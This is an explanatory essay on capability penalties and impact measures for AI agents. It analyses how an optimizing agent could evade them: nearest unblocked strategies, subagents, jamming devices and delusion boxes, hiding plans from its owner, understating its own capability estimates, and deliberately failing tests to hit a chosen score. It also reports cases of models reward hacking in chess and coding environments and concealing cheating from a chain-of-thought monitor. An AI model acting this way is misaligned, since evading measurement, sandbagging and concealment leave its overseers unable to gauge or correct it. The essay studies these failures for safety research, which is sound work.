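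Someone also has to work out what the forbidden subject covers. O'Brien and colleagues took their target from an existing benchmark and did not settle where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge should lie. The benchmark's makers say its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Always choosing the longest of the four answers still scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues had to prepare stricter versions before they could trust the results.

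### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends that people instead list the kinds of plan they approve, and that the AI stay within them. A capability penalty designed this way would apply to any gain in capability outside the approved list, so nobody would have to imagine a dangerous capability to forbid it.

An agent limited to approved capabilities is less useful. Suppose 5 of the 1,225 pairs of skills are dangerous. A designer who forbids only four of them leaves the fifth available. Approving 200 harmless pairs instead blocks all five, but it also blocks the other 1,020 harmless pairs. The agent can't deliver a parcel, for example, if nobody has approved reading labels together with driving a van. It will also be least helpful when something unexpected happens. If its owner locks her passport in the safe and forgets the code, the agent can't help her until someone amends the list.

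Approving skills one at a time would take less work, but the oven dial, the dripping tap and the guessing game would then all be on the list, and the agent could combine them freely. To prevent that, the designer has to approve whole tasks or particular combinations of skills. The three household notes raise the same problem if the designer approves documents separately. A permitted list also doesn't help with dual use, because the locksmith's agent needs approval for the same skill a burglar would want.

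Deciding case by case may work better for dual-use capabilities. Barez and colleagues suggest context-dependent access controls. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could filter a subject out of a model, then give the model a database on that subject when it works for trusted users. This relies on the filtered model's ability to understand what it reads. The locksmith's agent could receive the manual for a lock once the owner had proved that the safe was hers. The company would need a reliable way to check such claims, and the agent would have to lose what it had learned from the manual before the next job.

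### Counting the goals that a gain serves

Turner's contrast between narrow and general improvements suggests a test that needs no list of capabilities. The designer counts how many attainable utilities an improvement changes. The improvement is narrow if it changes only a few and general if it changes most of them. Turner suspected that the choice of goals hardly matters, because power helps achieve many different goals.

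The table applies the test to an agent with 100 auxiliary goals, one of which is an open safe. The counts are invented, but they show where the test goes wrong.

| What the agent gains | Goals affected | Result of the test | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better layout for one warehouse | 2 | allow | allow |
| A large supply of computing power | 90 | penalize | penalize |
| The code to the safe | 1 | allow | penalize |
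| A second language | 60 | penalize | allow |

Measuring the size of the changes as well as their number doesn't correct this. As we saw, learning the code changes the average over 100 goals by about 0.01. If learning a language raises 60 of them by 0.05 each, the average changes by 0.03, so the penalty for learning the language is about three times the penalty for learning the code.

The test can also misclassify an improvement that has uses nobody has noticed yet. A method for packing one van might work equally well for scheduling meetings and assigning hospital beds. If the model that calculates the attainable utilities doesn't include those uses, the test will classify the method as narrow when the agent develops it.

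The designer can correct the result for the safe by giving "safe open" half of the total weight and dividing the other half equally among the remaining 99 goals. Learning the code then counts for about 0.5 and learning the language for about 0.015. But this works only because the designer already knew that the safe mattered. If one of the other goals is an open bank vault that nobody thought to single out, learning the vault's code counts for only 0.005.

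## How an optimizing agent gets around the measure

A gap in a capability measure does no harm until the agent exploits it. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan probably will, because a plan scores higher if it gains a capability without the penalty.

### Blocking one plan promotes the next

Suppose the slip with the code is in its drawer and the agent has four plans. It can open the drawer and read the slip, which takes 1 unit of effort, or photograph it through a gap, which takes 2. It can also guess, or it can do what the designer wants and ask the owner, who agrees six times in ten.

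| Plan | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 200 for opening the drawer | Second penalty of 200 for photographing the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 99 | −101 | −101 |
| Photograph the slip | 98 | 98 | −102 |
| Ask the owner | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guess | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first penalty lowers the agent's best score by 1, and the agent still gets the code without permission. Raising that penalty to two million would change nothing, because the new best plan doesn't incur it. Two penalties are enough here because only two plans score higher than asking. If there were fifty more ways to get the code, each scoring between 60 and 98, the designer would need fifty more penalties, and might discover each plan only after blocking the one before.

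Arbital calls the plan that becomes the agent's top choice after another is blocked the nearest unblocked strategy, and predicts the problem when three conditions hold. The agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that a plan similar to the blocked one scores well for the same reason. The domain must be too rich for anyone to check every similar plan, which rules out tic-tac-toe. And the designer must lack a complete specification of what they value. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions count as wins, so its programmers don't have to keep adding prohibitions. The agent at the safe meets all three conditions, since its reward depends on the safe being open and not on the owner's consent.

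Arbital illustrates the argument with an imaginary AI that wants to make people happy. When it becomes clever enough to think of giving them heroin, its programmers deduct 100 from its score for doing so. It switches to cocaine, then to researching a drug that isn't on the list. After further penalties, it builds a separate machine to administer heroin, pays people to administer it, and plans an advertising campaign. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage, and everything seems fine. Then it becomes capable enough to resist further editing and thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

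Each penalty in the story works until the AI can think of more options. This is a problem for a capability penalty because any capability growth it fails to measure may help the agent find another gap in the measure.

In a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s, the rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, used warships as tenders so that damaged ships could swap places with fresh ones. The organizers slowed the swap from 1982. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

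### What a loophole is worth

Arbital's *Low impact* applies the argument to impact measures. The more a perfect measure would restrict an AI, the more the AI gains from finding a loophole in an imperfect one. In the safe example, a perfect and sufficiently heavy penalty leaves the agent with a blind guess worth 0.1. A loophole that lets the agent get the code is therefore worth 99.9, and the agent would put up to that much effort into finding one. If the safe held 10,000, the loophole would be worth 9,990, and raising β to match the larger prize would not reduce this.

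Some loopholes only require the agent to substitute one form of capability for another, such as using a scanner instead of knowing the code, or another machine's computation instead of its own. A penalty based on attainable utility over many goals leaves less room for such substitutions, so the agent has to interfere with the measurement to avoid it.

Turner listed several such tactics when he proposed attainable utility preservation in 2018. In one, the agent could build a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and controls what the agent observes. Suppose the agent acquires a master key that opens both the safe and a bank vault, and "vault open" is an auxiliary goal. The device jams the key when the agent is trying to open the vault for its own sake, but lets the key work when opening the vault would help it open the safe. The agent's measured ability to open vaults stays the same,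 although it can enter the vault whenever its task gives it a reason to.

The agent could also act in advance to cancel a later penalty. Suppose the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, after nine steps of waiting in each case, as in Turner's gridworlds. At step 0 the agent arranges for a screen to display the code at step 12. The comparison stops at step 9, so it registers no gain. At step 5 the agent reads the code on the slip, seven steps before the screen would show it. The comparison for this action is made at step 14, when the agent would have known the code anyway, so it again registers no gain. Turner's 2018 formula would catch this because it also measures the immediate gain. Arbital describes a version with physical effects, in which an AI told to paint cars also sets up a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather.

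The agent can also delay the gain until the measured period is over. Turner suggested measuring over about a hundred years, far longer than he wanted the agent to plan ahead. The agent might also hide its plans. If the owner would switch it off on learning that it had the code, his reaction would change what the agent could achieve, so concealment reduces the penalty.

Turner's remedy was intent verification. An agent working towards its goal should take only actions that improve its prospects for that goal compared with doing nothing. He proposed a penalty of 1.01 for any other action, more than the task can ever be worth on his scale of 0 to 1. The agent would therefore not fit the jamming device or hide the plan from the owner, since neither brings it closer to the prize.

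The test works only if the agent's actions are small. An action as broad as "go to the shops and buy food" could help with the task overall and still include fitting the device. For broad actions, Turner suggested letting the agent follow the plan it would have chosen without any penalty, and stopping it when the impact becomes too large. He expected intent verification to deal with the tactics on his list but had no proof. He also thought there were probably tactics he hadn't listed.

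### An agent that restricts itself

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong found a tactic that has been harder to stop. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets it out in a gridworld with two buttons. The agent earns 1 when any robot presses the blue button. The measure is how well the agent could get the red button pressed, which starts at γ⁸ because the red button is eight moves away. The penalty applies to any increase in this measure above what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent avoiding the penalty takes a winding route of 28 moves.

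However, the agent can assemble a robot from nearby parts and program it to go down the short corridor, which takes nine moves. This robot is a subagent, a separate system that the agent builds or directs to act for it. When the subagent is one move from the red button, the agent is still eight moves away, so the measure is still γ⁸ and there is no penalty. With γ = 0.99, the blue button is worth 0.75 by the long route and 0.87 if the agent spends five turns building the subagent. Building is the better plan whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns.

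The trick works only if the subagent disobeys the agent. If the agent could make the robot press the red button by shouting "go south", the agent's measured ability would rise to γ. The agent keeps the measure low by giving up control over a subagent that will pursue the agent's goal anyway.

Under this baseline, the only remaining restriction on the subagent is against pressing the red button. If it were going to press the button, the agent could achieve that goal just by waiting, and the measure would rise. Armstrong describes the result as a shift from forbidding the power to do something to forbidding only the use of that power. An agent with "vault open" as an auxiliary goal could therefore build a machine that can open vaults, as long as the machine never opens one.

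The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with one step of inaction, removes even that restriction. The agent programs the robot to stand still for its first two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. During those two turns the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so completing the robot doesn't change the measure. Afterwards the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty.

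The designer could count the subagent's abilities as the agent's own, but would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that the agent could instead set a boulder rolling towards the blue button. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had chosen to turn south. A robot with fixed programming is hard to tell apart from the boulder, since neither was ever going to turn.

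The agent may not need a second machine. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can go down the short corridor itself, because a robot that can't turn can't reach the red button. Armstrong claims more generally that an agent can restrict its own future actions to get around any penalty defined by what it could do in future.

Subagents are a bigger problem for capability penalties than for penalties on side effects. Armstrong found that, with the inaction baseline, an agent can use subagents to become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not to become weaker. If the penalty applies to lost abilities, an agent that gives its only pair of legs to an independent robot is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button. A capability penalty applies to gains, so it lacks this protection.

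Armstrong's *Appendix* shows how much power the measure can miss. Its gridworld has glowing squares that permanently give a robot the ability to teleport anywhere. A penalty based on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach keeps the agent exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square, zigzagging down a long corridor. If the agent builds a subagent instead, the subagent goes straight to a glowing square and teleports to the goal. When the penalty also applies to losses of ability, the subagent can promise to take the agent to the red button in two turns on request. This promise keeps the agent's measured ability constant, even though the agent never makes the request.

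Arbital credits Armstrong with a related problem in which two AIs have the same task. If either stopped, the other would take over its share, so each can calculate that its own work makes almost no difference. A capability measure with an inaction baseline could fail in the same way. Suppose a twin would read the slip and send the agent the code if the agent did nothing. If the agent reads the slip instead, its measured capability does not increase.

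### The exchange over fixes

Turner called this the main open challenge in impact measurement, and he tried to address it in his 2020 equations by using the agent's own reward R as the auxiliary goal. If the auxiliary goal were survival, an agent could build a machine that restricted its survival whenever it tried to maximize survival, and its measured ability would stay flat while it gained power over everything else. But an agent can't get better at R while its ability to pursue R stays flat, and a subagent that permanently restricted that ability would defeat the purpose of building one.

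Armstrong replied that the subagent needs to hold the agent back for only one turn. Suppose the agent can complete the subagent now, or pause and complete it next turn. The agent programs the subagent so that, if completed now, it restrains the agent for one turn and then maximizes R, and if completed next turn, it maximizes R at once. Either way, the subagent starts maximizing R at the same time. The agent's prospects are therefore the same whether it completes the subagent now or pauses, so there is no increase to penalize. From then on the agent does nothing, and the subagent is free to maximize R.

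Intent verification might block that last turn, since it requires a strict improvement over doing nothing, but Turner's 2020 equations don't include it. Turner said he basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether another design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself. He remained hopeful because earlier objections had turned out to come from design choices that could be fixed, but he admitted that this one had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix.

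### Proofs about imperfect objectives

These examples depend on particular formulas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* examines what happens in general when an agent optimizes an objective that leaves something out. It describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a stand-in objective, or proxy, that includes only some of the attributes.

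Their example is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Here is one possible course of events, if no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
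|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization raises the true value at first, so a designer who checked the system partway would see an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that optimization eventually pushes the true value below any given level. This second result requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the last condition means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

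The theorem applies to a capability penalty if the absence of each kind of capability is treated as an attribute. The agent's objective then includes its task and the absence of measured capabilities, but omits the absence of unmeasured ones. If the task requires some capability, the agent will acquire the unmeasured kinds. The theorem applies less strongly when the agent can do its task well without gaining any capability, because the agent then has no trade-off to exploit.

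Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second, which they show can work in theory, is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. The programmers in the happiness story do much the same until their AI starts resisting, whereas the robot in this model always accepts its new objective.

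Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true value. Suppose three policies are worth 0, 1 and 10 to the designer and score 0, 5 and 10 on the proxy. The proxy ranks them correctly, so an agent limited to these three can't game it. But an agent that can randomize might choose the best policy with probability 0.49 and the worst otherwise. This mixture is worth 4.9 on average and also scores 4.9. Switching from it to the middle policy raises the score to 5 but lowers the true value to 1.

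The theorem applies when both objectives add up rewards for states and actions. If the agent can use any randomized policy, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective, leaving aside cases where an objective rates all policies equally. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, a safe proxy can sometimes rank them differently. The theorem doesn't measure how much harm gaming would do. In the example, an agent that optimized the proxy perfectly would still choose the best policy.

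In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that designers should limit optimization itself. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They draw on earlier mathematical results about a measure's error, its score minus the true value. When extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

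Suppose the true value of a plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the proxy is accurate for all but one plan in 10,000. That plan is disastrous, but it evades the measure and scores 1,000.

| Plans the agent considers | Average value of the best plan if none evades the measure | Chance that the agent picks a disastrous plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 63% |
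| 100,000 | 99.999 | over 99.99% |

After the first hundred plans, more searching gains less than one point and makes disaster almost certain. A designer who knew these numbers would stop the search early. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know them in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They therefore want a safety margin, which developers could create by stopping training early or limiting a model's complexity.

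Their argument supports caution, but a developer can't use it to work out how much optimization is too much. The results they cite cover only particular families of probability distributions, and they judge, but don't prove, that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI.

### Two replies

In a comment on Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy, Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted it would matter. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize a goal minus an ad hoc penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed" for many reasons. He argued that people who want something they can't define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's preferred alternative, an agent that takes the actions a person would approve of, would probably turn out to maximize something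 over a rich set of options once somebody filled in the details.

Christiano's reply is a strong objection to capability penalties, because they are a goal minus a penalty. It looks weaker now as a prediction about what people would build, since the length penalties in recent training methods have the same form, although their purpose is to save money.

Armstrong suggested that an AI could learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. The robot could work out what the rules are meant to prevent and stop breaking vases of any color, without waiting for a rule about red ones. Armstrong hoped that, with enough varied examples, an AI might infer restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

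This would help most when the intended rule is also the simplest explanation of the examples, as it is with the vases, but it could fail badly when another explanation is simpler. If people press a button to give the AI its reward, "reward comes from the button" may fit the evidence better than any rule about vases. Armstrong himself asked whether such an AI might learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. With a capability penalty, the rule "don't gain capabilities that the designer can detect" would fit every past patch.

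### Evidence from trained models

Recent language models exploit flaws in how people score them. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a chess engine. Models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win, once they inferred that the opponent was too strong to beat legally. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol used exploits in METR's tests, which shows that the problem persists in much stronger models. In both cases the models were trying to get a reward or a pass mark, so these results provide little evidence of how a model would respond to a penalty.

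The model that avoided a penalty on word count by reasoning in Chinese is a closer match, because it reduced the measured quantity without necessarily reasoning less. An experiment that OpenAI researchers published in 2025 is closer still. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat, and its chain of thought mentioned the cheating. The researchers then added a penalty for thoughts that a monitor flagged as showing an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A penalty on test results could likewise train an agent to do badly on the tests while keeping the capability.

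## Agents estimating their own capability gains

A penalty on test results depends on something people measure, but most capability penalties depend on a forecast of what the agent could do after an action, usually made by the agent itself. In attainable utility preservation, for example, the agent calculates the attainable utilities from its own model of the world. A penalty on skill needs a harder forecast. An agent trying to open a safe has to predict, before it practises on other safes, that practice will raise its chance of success from 0.001 to 0.1. People can test the agent's skill themselves, but only after it has practised.

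### Predicting a more capable successor

In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* draws the general conclusion that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. So an agent that rewrites its own code has to approve the new version without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do.

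But a penalty needs only a summary, such as the chance that the new version could open the safe, rather than the exact moves. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why a summary can be easier to predict. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You would give the same probabilities for either program's next move, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Similarly, an agent could know from other agents' results that practice leads to success one time in ten, without knowing which codes it would try.

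Attainable utility, the value of the best possible plan, is harder to determine without results to consult, because an agent can only compare the plans it thinks of. Suppose it knows a way to use a graphics card that has a one-in-ten chance of decrypting an encrypted note, but doesn't know of another way that always works. It will estimate the card's contribution at about 0.1, when the true value is about 1. If the agent values each plan correctly, overlooking plans can only make its estimate of what it could achieve too low. Random errors in valuing plans tend to make the estimate too high, because the plan that looks best is often one the agent has overrated.

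Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss the theoretical side in *Vingean Reflection*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not account for the limit on how well an agent can predict a smarter successor. They review work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, but acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

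Even a reasonable forecast can greatly underestimate a capability gain, because an agent often learns what a skill is worth only after acquiring it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that this make of dial gives useful clicks. The expected gain from practice is then about 0.01, and the agent is penalized by that amount. If the clicks turn out to be useful, the actual gain is 0.099, so the forecast, though right on average, is about ten times too low in the one case the designer was worried about.

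### What language models can predict about themselves

Researchers have mostly studied the easier question of whether a model can predict its success at tasks with its current abilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from a 52-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model, with an extra output, to predict from the question alone the share of its answers that were correct.

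An estimator's AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An estimator trained on trivia alone scored 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.687 on programming tasks and 0.606 on a story-completion test. Training it on programming and story completion as well raised those two scores to 0.881 and 0.853.

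"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports a result that comes close to a forecast of a capability gain. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had an 18% chance of knowing the answer, according to the estimator. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, though nobody had trained the estimator to take account of such articles. A similar estimator could register the gain from a slip of paper with the code on it.

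Models overestimate their abilities on longer and harder work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments. In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

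The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row, worth $1 for a success and −$1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The model saw the result of every contract it accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more cautious and was no better at picking out the tasks it could do.

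In the third experiment, models worked through 499 software problems and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of 100 software problems. One copy of a model attempted each problem, and other copies estimated its chance of success, either from the problem alone or after reading the finished solution.

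| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after reading the solution | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after reading the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimators did slightly worse after seeing the solution, perhaps because a plausible-looking patch made them more confident, but with 100 problems none of these differences is statistically significant. Newer models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked several to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting, and they overestimated it by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 41 (Qwen3.5-9B).

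A capability penalty depends on the difference between two estimates, so overconfidence doesn't make it too strict if both estimates are off by the same amount. But an estimate already near 100% has little room to rise, so the penalty can miss real gains. Gemini's estimates before an attempt averaged 99%. If training tripled its real success rate from 22% to 66%, its estimate could rise by at most one point on average, and the penalty would miss nearly the whole gain. None of these experiments had a model forecast what it would be able to do after further training, and a penalty on learning needs that forecast.

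Developers already use models to judge how far AI capability has progressed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports on an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt under human oversight. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks into 542 categories, Claude studied how the work was done, and a separate Claude judge assigned the level of automation. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI work. Developers could survey people instead, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys.

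### Why training favours low estimates

So far nobody has penalized the model for a high estimate. Now suppose the designer does, by training an agent on

reward = prize − β · (the agent's own estimate of its gain)

For any given action, a lower estimate means a higher reward, so training makes low estimates more likely. The true gain doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing corrects an estimate that is too low.

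Suppose two agents face the safe, with β set at 200. Reading the slip in the drawer raises the chance of success by 0.999. One agent estimates this gain accurately, while the other's estimator gives a tenth of the true value. Each agent chooses the action it expects to earn the higher reward.

| | Accurate estimator | Estimator that reports a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain from reading | 0.999 | 0.0999 |
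| Penalty for reading | 199.8 | 20.0 |
| Reward for reading | −99.8 | 80.0 |
| What the agent does | guesses | reads the slip |
| Average reward | 0.1 | 80.0 |

Training will favour the second agent, which is less accurate and more capable. Raising β to just above 1,000 would stop it from reading the slip, but only until training produced an estimator that reported a hundredth. Training favours lower estimates even when both agents behave identically. For example, if the job requires both to read a parcel label, the one that reports a smaller gain from reading it still scores higher.

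A low estimate may be an honest error, such as overlooking a use for the graphics card. Such errors would occur even without a penalty, and better information reduces them. A low estimate may also be a bias produced by training, as with the second agent, and the low figure may then be the only one the network computes. A designer could look for this bias by training copies with different values of β and checking whether estimates fall as β rises.

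The remaining possibility is that the agent deliberately understates its estimate, acting on one figure and reporting a lower one. Comparing its statements with its choices could reveal this. Barkan and colleagues' contracts are worth accepting only if the chance of success is above one half, so if an agent claims a 10% chance but keeps accepting them, its choices don't match its stated estimate. In their experiment, the models' choices fitted their stated estimates fairly well, which suggests that the estimates were sincere. But those models had no reason to understate, and an agent that had one could also decline contracts to make its choices match its false estimate.

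### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a related problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a device, the delusion box, that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximizes observed reward would set the box to show the highest reward and ignore the outside world. They argued that an agent would also use the box if its goal were defined by its observations or if it only tried to predict them. A knowledge-seeking agent would not use it, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

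An agent with a capability penalty might use such a box to display failed attempts to open practice safes. If the estimate came from those displays, the agent could become an expert while its measured skill stayed at zero.

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), distinguish tampering with the inputs to a reward function from tampering with the function itself. Their main remedy for tampering with the function is to have the agent judge every future plan by its present reward function. Suppose the agent could edit its estimator to return zero and then read the slip. That plan scores 100 under the edited function but −99.8 under the present one, so the agent has no reason to make the edit. However, some agents of this kind also have a reason to stop people from correcting the function.

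One of their remedies for tampered inputs is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of on its raw observations. An agent that remembers setting the delusion box would then gain nothing from the false display. This helps a planner, but it makes the penalty depend even more on the agent's judgement. Neither remedy addresses the bias in the two-agent example, where the training algorithm changed the estimator without the agent ever planning to.

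### An estimator trained only for accuracy

The obvious response is to have a separate network, rather than the agent, estimate the agent's performance. A designer could train this network only for accuracy and make sure that the agent's reward never adjusts the network's weights, so that training doesn't reward it for underestimating.

Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that one model can learn to predict another. They trained copies of two models, A and B, which had similar ability but had learned from different data, to predict which trivia questions A could answer. Both copies scored an AUROC of 0.863. In predicting B's answers, the copy of B scored 0.872 and the copy of A scored 0.846. An outside estimator therefore lost little or nothing compared with a model estimating itself, at least when the two models were about equally capable and the estimator could learn from thousands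 of the other's results.

Conditions are less favourable under a capability penalty. The agent keeps changing, so an estimator trained on its past results becomes outdated. New skills also take the agent into unfamiliar subjects, where Kadavath and colleagues' estimator did much worse. It was mostly underconfident on those subjects, so it would tend to underestimate capability. Collecting better training data would mean letting the agent attempt the things the designer wants to prevent, or finding harmless substitutes. The agent can also learn to favour gains that the estimator misses, as it can with any fixed measure.

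### Paying for calibrated forecasts

Instead of replacing the agent's forecast, the designer could reward the agent for getting it right. If the agent states a probability c, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier score in its positive form is

score = 1 − (c − Y)²

When the true chance of success is p, the average score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

and this is highest when c equals p. An agent with a 0.1 chance averages 0.91 if it says so and about 0.902 if it says 0.01.

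*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used this rule to train a small agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step the agent stated its chance of finishing the task, and the reward combined the eventual result with the accuracy of the forecast. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded as often as before. It learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, and a capability measure mostly needs that ability. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

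In other tests, which used recorded runs, a formula based only on step number and output length predicted success better than the trained agent did in two of three environments. Part of the agent's apparent self-knowledge may therefore have been knowledge of how far along the task was, although some predictive power remained after Hathidara corrected for this.

Hathidara's agent incurred no penalty for a high forecast. Adding one changes the best answer. Suppose the reward includes w times the Brier score and subtracts β · c. The agent then does best by stating

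c = p − β/(2w)

or zero if that is negative. With β at 200 and w at 100, it should always state zero. To keep the understatement down to 0.01, the designer needs a w of 10,000. If the agent also estimates its own baseline ability, the same calculation rewards it for overstating that, since a higher starting point makes the gain look smaller.

A weight that large causes a worse problem, because it can reward deliberate failure. If an agent succeeds with probability p and forecasts honestly, its calibration score averages 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is one half and 1 when p is zero. Multiplied by 10,000, the difference is 2,500, so an agent that could open the safe half the time would score higher by failing on purpose and forecasting failure. Its forecasts would be perfect, but it would appear to have no skill. Hathidara avoided this by giving success and calibration equal weight. Ignoring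 the smaller terms, an honest agent then averages p + 1 − p(1 − p), or 1 + p², which always rises with its real success rate.

The scoring rule is safer in the separate estimator, which doesn't control whether the agent succeeds.

### Settling up later

A designer could also accept the agent's estimate at first and correct it after a test. The objective first subtracts a penalty of β times the estimated gain. After the test, it subtracts a second penalty of β times the difference (measured gain minus estimated gain). The two penalties add up to β times the measured gain, regardless of the estimate.

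The delay between the agent's estimate and the later correction matters because the agent discounts later rewards and penalties. Suppose it reads the slip, claims to have gained nothing, collects the prize of 100 at once and faces the correction 100 steps later. With β = 200 and γ = 0.99, the correction of 199.8 is discounted to 73.1. The agent comes out 26.9 ahead, so it reads the slip. The designer can fix this by multiplying the late correction by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, to offset the discounting.

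A designer can also use measured results to correct a systematic error directly. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit its actual results, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't help the model distinguish the problems it will solve from the ones it won't. Rescaling also works only while the error stays the same. If a designer multiplies the second agent's estimates by ten and keeps training it with the penalty, training will favour an estimator that reports a hundredth of the actual gain.

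Penalizing an agent for a capability gain after a test can't prevent the gain, because the agent already has the skill and the penalty doesn't remove it. The method also assumes that the agent does its best on the test, even though a lower score would reduce the penalty.

For now, poor self-knowledge makes that kind of cheating clumsy. Suppose an agent can pass 70 tests out of 100, believes it can pass all of them and wants to score 50. It fails 50 on purpose but passes only about 35 of the rest. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough that people would probably notice. An agent trained to forecast its own results accurately would know which 70 it could pass, fail 20 of those on purpose and score exactly 50.
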